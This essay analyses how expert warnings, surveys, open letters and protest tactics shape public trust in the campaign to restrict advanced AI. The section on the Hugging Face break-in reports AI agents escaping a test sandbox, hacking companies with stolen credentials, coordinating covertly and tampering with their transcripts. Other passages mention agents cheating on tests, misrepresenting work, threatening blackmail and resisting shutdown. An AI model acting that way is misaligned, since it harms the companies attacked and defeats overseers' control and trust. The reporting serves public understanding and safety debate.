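In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further again with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* named signatories such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, neither of whom is an authority on machine learning. Disagreement among scientists gave readers of the 2023 statement a reason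 to doubt its warning, but because the proposed ban would last until scientists broadly agreed, anyone who accepts the 2025 demand will see the same disagreement as a reason to wait.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needed them. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work.

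The signatories had authority mainly because they worked on the systems every day, but many readers couldn't check that they did. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first evening, under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

The paper by Chan and colleagues followed in September, and its more than 20 authors included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Because it sets out evidence on both sides, specialists can dispute it in ways they couldn't dispute a single sentence. But most newspaper readers probably encountered it as another warning from important people. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) opened its report with the authors' employers. It added that the authors had taken part in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had declined to comment.

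Bengio signed both of the 2023 texts, Pachocki signed the employees' statement, and both men co-wrote the paper. Adding up the signatures would count people like them more than once, and even someone who signed only one letter was agreeing to wording that others had chosen. The lists, like a joint statement by the dam engineers, are therefore weaker evidence than the number of names suggests.

### How divided are the experts?

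The largest survey dates from 2023, when 2,778 AI researchers answered questions about the future of their field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the results for 1,321 of them, who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. At least half of these researchers therefore thought the disaster very unlikely. But if it killed all eight billion people, a 5 percent chance of it would mean an expected loss of 400 million lives.

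A smaller survey shows how easily people can misread expert opinion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. A journalist could truthfully report either that most of these experts think researchers should worry or that a large minority think the danger is exaggerated.

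The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A researcher could agree with them and still put the chance of extinction decades from now at 5 percent.

Field found that 63 percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. The experts least familiar with ideas like this were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

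Field takes this as a sign that the sceptics need a better grounding in the arguments. But people may read about AI safety because they are already worried. Astrologers know more about birth charts than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about a tenth replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from his own fellowship programme.

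Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and some experts have since changed their minds. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

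### Why some experts aren't worried

Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement (AIwire, 2023). Field says he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun argues that language models, which learn mostly from text, lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people seek power because they evolved as social animals, and engineers needn't build that drive into a machine. They could build safety limits into its goals and improve it gradually, as they did with jet engines.

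Marcus has long argued that language models fail in unfamiliar situations because they imitate patterns in their training data, and that making them larger won't fix this. He signed the pause letter anyway. Unreliable systems used carelessly can do harm, for instance by spreading false information, even if they aren't superhuman.

Recent progress has weakened doubts about what AI can do. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from only seconds in 2023. But these systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, much as Marcus would expect.

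LeCun's point about motives is harder to settle. His opponents reply that a system could resist shutdown without wanting to dominate anyone, because staying on would help it with nearly any goal. Nobody has a superintelligence to test either view on. Skill at building today's models may also be weak evidence that someone can predict what a very different system would do, and that applies to Hinton as much as to LeCun.

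### The contrast with climate science

Climate scientists agree far more about their main conclusion than AI researchers do about AI risk. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues examined almost 12,000 summaries of climate papers. Of those that took a position on whether people were causing global warming, 97 percent agreed that they were. Climate scientists can also compare past forecasts with decades of measurements, whereas AI researchers are forecasting the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet.

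The campaign about AI risk depends more on each famous expert than the climate movement does on any one scientist. A voter who stops trusting one climate scientist will hear the same conclusion from thousands of others. If she stops trusting Hinton, she can turn to LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and says there is no need to worry. She may also use other clues to decide whom to believe, such as who stands to gain.

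Disagreement among experts does less harm to campaigners who only want to delay a new technology, as the opponents of GM food found. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can argue that experts who can't agree whether it is safe shouldn't build it. But a ban would mean giving up whatever medical and economic benefits the technology might bring, and voters may want more than doubt about its safety before they accept that.

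### Warning about their own products

Many of the experts work for the companies building the technology, and some run them. Critics suspect that warnings about AI's power also advertise the product, and that strict rules would suit large companies that can afford to comply. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes political groups, backed by Meta, OpenAI and others, that accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation to favour Anthropic. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and some of its early money came from the AI safety movement's biggest donors, but the groups making the accusation also have money at stake.

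Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a "real risk" that many campaigners are too close to the industry to propose anything that would hurt it much.

Other people hear the same warnings as testimony against the speaker's own interest, like a brewer's warning about alcohol. When a financial interest damaged the credibility of scientists' claims in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues, readers could easily see which conclusion the interest favored. They can't easily tell whether AI executives gain from their warnings, which might attract investors or might frighten customers and bring in costly rules.

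The employees' statement doesn't resolve this. Experts told Nolan that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the signatories wanted rules that would bind everyone. Both a sincere executive and one who mainly wanted the government to restrain competitors would sign a statement like that.

Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. OpenAI delayed its own work by suspending some training after a security breach in July 2026. Bengio works at a university and a nonprofit institute, so the charge that he is selling a product fits him poorly.

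Fortune (2026) reports that by 2025 Hinton was also predicting that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment, and that he blamed the economic system. His scientific work gives him no special authority on that subject, but listeners can judge the claim partly from their own experience of employers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July breach gave the public evidence that didn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks in what it thought was a sealed environment. The agents found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

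Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the tests, and had already told the police, so people didn't have to rely only on an AI company's description of its own product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

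Politicians soon cited such incidents as evidence. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers pointed to reports of agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this behaviour a "warning shot". A legislator can make that argument without understanding instrumental convergence or mentioning Hinton.

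Explaining the break-in still takes specialists. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Early reports said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the scoring worked. InfoCom reports that the investigators worked under an agreement with OpenAI and needed AI to analyse the operation because it was so large.

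The break-in also does not show that a future system could kill everyone. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, it made a danger easy to understand but did not settle how bad the worst case would be. A sceptic could fairly point out that Hugging Face stopped the attack.

### Whom the public trusts

In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 59 percent of American adults and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues found that year that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences, but that opinion of AI scientists was less divided by party. Nobody seems to have asked comparable questions about AI campaigners.

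Distrust of AI companies can help a campaign to restrict them, but it becomes a problem when the campaign relies on the companies' own staff to say how dangerous the technology is.

There is little direct evidence on whether expert endorsement changes opinion about AI. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, 70 percent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with its wording. But the poll can't show how many would have agreed without the famous signatories. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026, and their median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Sixty percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did.

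Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to hear about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also heard an hour of argument and questions, so the change may not have come from his standing as an expert.

Arguments can change people's views without an expert's name attached. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Reading it increased the share who wanted political action by 6.7 percentage points.

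In the group that read no statement, only 24 percent knew that language models work by prediction. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have done better. Yet 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to act on automation and AI. Most of these people can't have reached their opinions by following the technical debate.

Extinction worries the public much less. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety. People in that research ranked extinction last among their possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. For a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on persuading elite institutions. Campaigners have now begun paying online creators to reach the wider public.

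These creators bring audiences that trust them, but they don't always share the experts' views or keep to their wording. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". Another creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

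### Is the dependence weakening?

The campaign to ban superintelligence still depends heavily on experts. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether extinction is a serious possibility, let alone whether it could happen soon. Because the experts disagree, the campaign has less expert support to fall back on than the climate movement does if its best-known scientists lose credibility. The demand for rules on AI in general depends much less on experts, since people who fear for their jobs or have read about the break-in can want rules whatever they think of Hinton.

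The 2026 incidents have made it easier to argue that AI systems can escape their developers' control. But the argument about speed has become harder to make. In 2023 anyone could try GPT-4 and form an opinion of it, whereas the case for an intelligence explosion rests on what AI systems are doing inside a few companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from those companies and placing independent auditors inside some of them. The public would then have to trust the auditors, but unlike the companies, the auditors would not be selling the product.

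## What have radical protests over AI done to the credibility of the warnings?

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, two groups protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. The first held a lawful rally whose speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that September. At noon, members of the second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the doors. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner.

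The campaign to restrict AI needs the public to believe former insiders like Kokotajlo and Coxon. If radical tactics make the public doubt such experts, the risk should be greatest when the experts protest at the same door on the same day as people whom police lead away in handcuffs.

### Who protests, and how

Until recently, most people who worried about advanced AI worked behind the scenes, in research jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". Street protests began in 2023 and are still small. The main campaign groups use quite different methods.

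| Group | Methods | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Advertising and lobbying, no demonstrations | Get politicians to act on the risk of extinction |
| PauseAI | Lawful protests and meetings with politicians | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems |
| Pull the Plug | Marches and public discussions | Binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop |
| Stop AI | Blockades and other civil disobedience | A permanent global ban on superintelligence |

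PauseAI started in the Netherlands in May 2023 and took its idea from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law and PauseAI wouldn't allow it. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman.

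A co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped set up the British group Pull the Plug in late 2025. Even so, the group's first big event was an ordinary march through London with PauseAI in early 2026, which briefly held up traffic. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* put the crowd at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. In March 2026, Stop AI joined a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race.

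Climate radicals usually tell people to listen to scientists, but Stop AI has treated many AI safety experts as opponents. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference in February 2025 and called the chair of the trust that helps govern Anthropic a murderer. The group has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, even though he too wants AI development to stop. Anyone who follows these quarrels can easily tell Stop AI from the experts, but most people don't follow them.

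### Blockades and hunger strikes

Police first arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI's offices in February 2025, when he and two others blocked the doors. The case drew more attention than the blockade had. That November, a member of the defence team walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena.

In September 2025, three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Reichstadter fasted at Anthropic, and Michaël Trazzi at Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi told Dazed, a British magazine, that he had looked for a demand that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might accept within weeks. He later wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter.

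Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic four days after the arrests of November 2026. Elliot Callender, 22, wanted the company to stop "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reported that he also wanted it to stop training AI altogether and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He was still fasting on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

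A hunger strike obstructs nobody and usually breaks no law, so it is radical only in that many people find it extreme. Like the dam engineer's arrest, it shows that the striker is sincere but not that he is right. Some people who share the strikers' fears took it as a sign of poor judgment. One argued in an online discussion that the community should assume that most people who decide to risk their lives for the cause have miscalculated.

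### Threats and an attack

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a report that a man linked to Stop AI had threatened them. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* cited a police recording of an allegation that he might have bought weapons. The man had posted that morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and the group later identified him as Kirchner. It alleged that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing the following April, and the claims about him remained allegations.

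On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Within three days, someone also fired a gun at the house, but the authorities attributed only the petrol bomb to hatred of AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (2026).

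The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. According to Stop AI, he had also asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

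Neither organisation planned or defended violence, so it is debatable whether the suspect counts as part of the movement's radical flank. But the radical flank effect depends on whether outsiders connect him with the movement, and some did within days.

### How critics used the violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but is "raising the stakes about doom". She argued that it shouldn't be surprising if someone takes extreme action when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Techdirt, a technology blog, had already used the November lockdown to criticise such rhetoric. After the petrol bomb attack, The Verge observed that "a handful of commentators" were using it to portray the wider AI safety movement as dangerous.

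These critics object to the warning more than to the tactics, so obeying the law doesn't help PauseAI much. Their criticism also differs from the loss of trust in the dam example, because a reader could agree with Weiss-Blatt and still think the scientists are competent and honest, but want them to speak more carefully. Such criticism might silence some experts without making anyone doubt them.

Altman also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, in Platformer, replied that Altman and other AI executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

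AI companies have published some of the same warnings as their critics, whereas the dam's owners said that the dam was safe. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that Anthropic said in the paperwork for its share sale that advanced AI systems without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, so this isn't quite an admission. Still, a reader who distrusts the protesters can find the claim in the company's own document.

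Moderate groups have taken seriously the danger of being associated with radicals. On the day of the petrol bomb attack, the head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, had hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. It quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. The groups evidently feared for their reputations, but their decisions don't show whether anyone's reputation suffered.

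### Is there evidence of damage?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI protest, or a survey that questioned the same people before and after one of these events. Comparing ordinary polls from different months wouldn't show a protest's effect, because opinion can also change for other reasons. In YouGov polls, support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development fell from 69 percent in April 2023 to 61 percent that July, before Stop AI existed.

 

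News about AI makes it even harder to isolate the effect of protest. Three months after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A later rise in concern about AI, or in the number of people joining PauseAI, could be due to the break-in, even if the attack had put some people off.

Officials and insiders don't seem to have shut the moderates out. Elmore was on her way to meetings with members of Congress when the petrol bomb hit, and had to spend part of the week answering questions about it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement on tools for slowing AI development. By late November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was considering a special legislative session on AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*. Callender had urged Californians to phone Newsom to ask for one, but other campaigners were lobbying for it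 too, and there is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him. Moderates might have had better access without the radicals.

News reports from 19 November show how easily readers could confuse the two protests. KTVU separated the rally from the blockade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* said the demonstrations "escalated" when Stop AI blocked the entrance, as if the rally and the blockade were one event. More than 100 people had demonstrated, but KQED's headline, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), was about the four people police arrested. Yet all three reports also presented the former researchers' concerns.

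Disowning a radical doesn't always work, either. Stop AI said in April that it had removed both its founders in 2025. In November, Reichstadter was at the blockade with a megaphone, and reporters still identified him as the group's co-founder.

Researchers could test the effect of that day quite cheaply. All participants would read a report of the rally, half would also read about the blockade and arrests, and everyone would then say how much they trusted Kokotajlo and AI scientists in general. About 500 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the loss of trust in the arrested environmental scientist's colleagues (d = 0.25).

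### The case against a protest movement

Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against a popular AI safety movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks that even lawful groups such as PauseAI, and not only those that stage blockades, could make serious policy organisations look like allies of "crackpot protesters".

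Which group counts as radical depends on the audience. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, the man police later named in connection with the lockdown said that PauseAI might seem radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public. Voters could therefore see PauseAI as moderate while congressional advisers see it as a radical flank.

Leicht accepts that activists can help moderates if people can clearly tell the two apart. He doubts they can in AI safety, because few outsiders know the field and the same donors may fund both kinds of group. The Austrian climate experiment supports his condition, since moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. PauseAI's funding also links the protest group to the publisher of the experts' letters, a real connection that opponents can point to. But the climate experiments didn't find that lawful protest by non-scientists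 damaged trust in scientists, and PauseAI's activities are closer to lawful protest than to blocking a train.

His other arguments don't depend on reputation:

- **Changing demands.** Useful policies change as the technology does. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal limit on the computing power used in training, would by 2025 have had an unworkable demand. Large movements find it hard to change course, because members see it as betrayal.
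- **No visible progress.** Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so a movement can't tell whether its policies work.
- **Capture.** People who join out of anger about jobs, the environment or big companies may take over the agenda.
- **Manufactured support.** Ninety-nine senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed that opposition to it was spontaneous. If donors organise the next wave of phone calls, politicians may discount them.

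ACT UP's history partly supports him on changing demands. Its treatment activists changed their position on placebos and laboratory markers, but the leading ones left to form a smaller group that chose its own members. AI protesters have also updated their main demand, and by November 2026 they were calling for a ban on RSI. That demand was close to current policy debates. Newsom's recommendations, for example, mentioned limiting the speed of automated AI research as a possible future step.

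But the new demand is hard to explain. Davis defined RSI as a theoretical point at which AI begins improving itself. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* called it a training method that nearly every leading lab probably uses already. Kokotajlo described it as AI systems developing other AI systems without human involvement. Depending on the definition, a ban would either forbid something that doesn't yet exist or stop much of the industry's current work, and voters have to ask an expert which definition is right.

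The London march looked a little like the capture Leicht fears. Many marchers worried about data centres' use of water or about AI copying artists' work, and those Transformer's reporter asked hadn't followed that week's main AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But capture has an advantage for credibility, because an illustrator can tell that she is losing commissions without hearing it from an expert like Geoffrey Hinton. The French farmers' union broadened its case against GM crops in the same way, and came to depend less on scientists. The drawback is that a law to protect illustrators might do nothing about superintelligence.

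Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for people with a particular stake, such as young people or workers. This advice fits the earlier cases fairly well, because farmers and people with AIDS could speak for themselves about what they stood to lose.

### Would confrontation drive away allies inside the companies?

AI companies employ many of the people most worried about their products. Critics of blockades fear that the tactic will make engineers who would have raised concerns side with their employer instead. One participant in an online debate linked this risk to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for a harmful action to go ahead if any one member of a large group can take it alone. Suppose 100 activists each decide independently whether to stage a blockade that would hurt the cause, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least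 one goes ahead is 87 percent.

So far the feared hostility isn't visible. The employees' statement came after blockades, an alleged threat to murder staff and an attack on a chief executive's home. Coxon left Anthropic and joined a protest outside it. But Coxon and the employees could have acted in spite of the radicals, and engineers who decided to keep quiet wouldn't appear in news reports. David Krueger, an AI professor who spoke at the November rally, doubted that it would persuade Anthropic's staff, but for a different reason. He thought some had become too accepting of the company's approach.

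Earlier movements also had allies on the inside. Reactor specialists at Oak Ridge helped the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the group remained an adviser despite the occupations at Seabrook. ACT UP insulted Anthony Fauci and still worked with him. But drug trials needed willing patients, while AI companies don't need Stop AI's help to train their models.

### The case for disruption

Supporters of direct action reply that polite methods are too weak for the size of the problem. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* compares the effect of even an ingenious policy passed under today's political constraints to that of a spiderweb on a Boeing 747. The essay calls for a mass movement to make a pause politically plausible. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* goes further and suggests roadblocks, office occupations and staged vandalism, tactics mostly borrowed from British climate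 groups.

Disruption can attract attention, but AI already gets more of it than when these groups began. A blockade helps most when few people have heard the experts' case, as in the dam example. By November 2026, AI agents had broken into companies, and the largest share sale on record had drawn reporters to Anthropic regardless of any protest. Just Stop Oil's experience is also discouraging, because most people had heard of the group but few could say what it wanted. "Ban RSI" would probably be harder to remember than "no new oil".

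Some activists expect moderates to gain by contrast with radicals. A commenter on one AI safety forum argued that a company or government can safely ignore a peaceful movement unless a more destructive one is recruiting from it. In that case, refusing to compromise would strengthen the movement it fears more. Haines interpreted the civil rights laws partly this way.

The argument requires that radicals can do the other side serious harm, and that the other side is able to make the concessions. Four people in a doorway did Anthropic very little harm, and a company can't easily concede a pause while its rivals continue. The contrast effect that Simpson and colleagues found is more likely to apply to AI, because it requires only that readers compare two groups. The effect was small, though, and their participants read a separate description of each group, whereas some readers on 19 November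 got a single story about both.

Nobody has studied whether radical protests have caused a backlash against AI experts, so supporters are right that none has been shown. Studies of climate protest are only partly reassuring, because most people already accepted climate science. Public opinion about extinction from AI is newer and the experts are divided, so trust in them may matter more.

If well-known AI researchers begin to get arrested, as may soon happen, the losses that Thürmer and colleagues measured for arrested scientists will be a better guide than the mild results for Just Stop Oil. KTVU's account of the blockade quotes Katja Grace of Berkeley, who led the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but doesn't say whether she helped block the doors.

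### Lessons from GM crops

In 2023, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests studied how European campaigners had stopped GM crops, to see what AI protesters could learn from them. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. The researcher concluded that protest could contribute to an American pause in AI development, but was unlikely to succeed in the short term without political allies.

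The GM campaign showed that small protests can attract a lot of coverage. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and the researcher found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Opinion changed quickly because of "trigger events", including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had no logical connection with the safety of GM food. The Hugging Face break-in is a more relevant trigger for concern about AI, because it involved the technology itself. Politicians have since cited such incidents, so AI campaigners have more potential allies than they did in 2023.

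The researcher also advised protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking risks on everyone's behalf. Many campaigners haven't followed this advice. In September 2026, protesters went to Downing Street with an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). That slogan would become less persuasive if the Anthropic researcher lost his reputation. Protesters could still object that nobody voted for the risk, though people would need some reason to think the risk was real.

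In other ways, GM crops are a poor comparison for AI. Shoppers saw no use for GM food and could buy something else, while many people use AI every day. National governments in Europe could block GM crops on their own, but a country that paused AI would worry about its rivals. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000, a heavy burden for a research institute but a small one for Anthropic, which was worth about $1.7 trillion on the day Stop AI blocked its doors.

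For these reasons, the researcher advised against sabotaging the supply of computer chips, but thought disrupting prominent AI events might be worth considering. A reader of the study objected that most plant scientists regard Europe's GM rules as a mistake. Because the movement behind those rules won without the trust of experts, campaigners who copy it may learn how to win a policy but will learn little about how to keep that trust.
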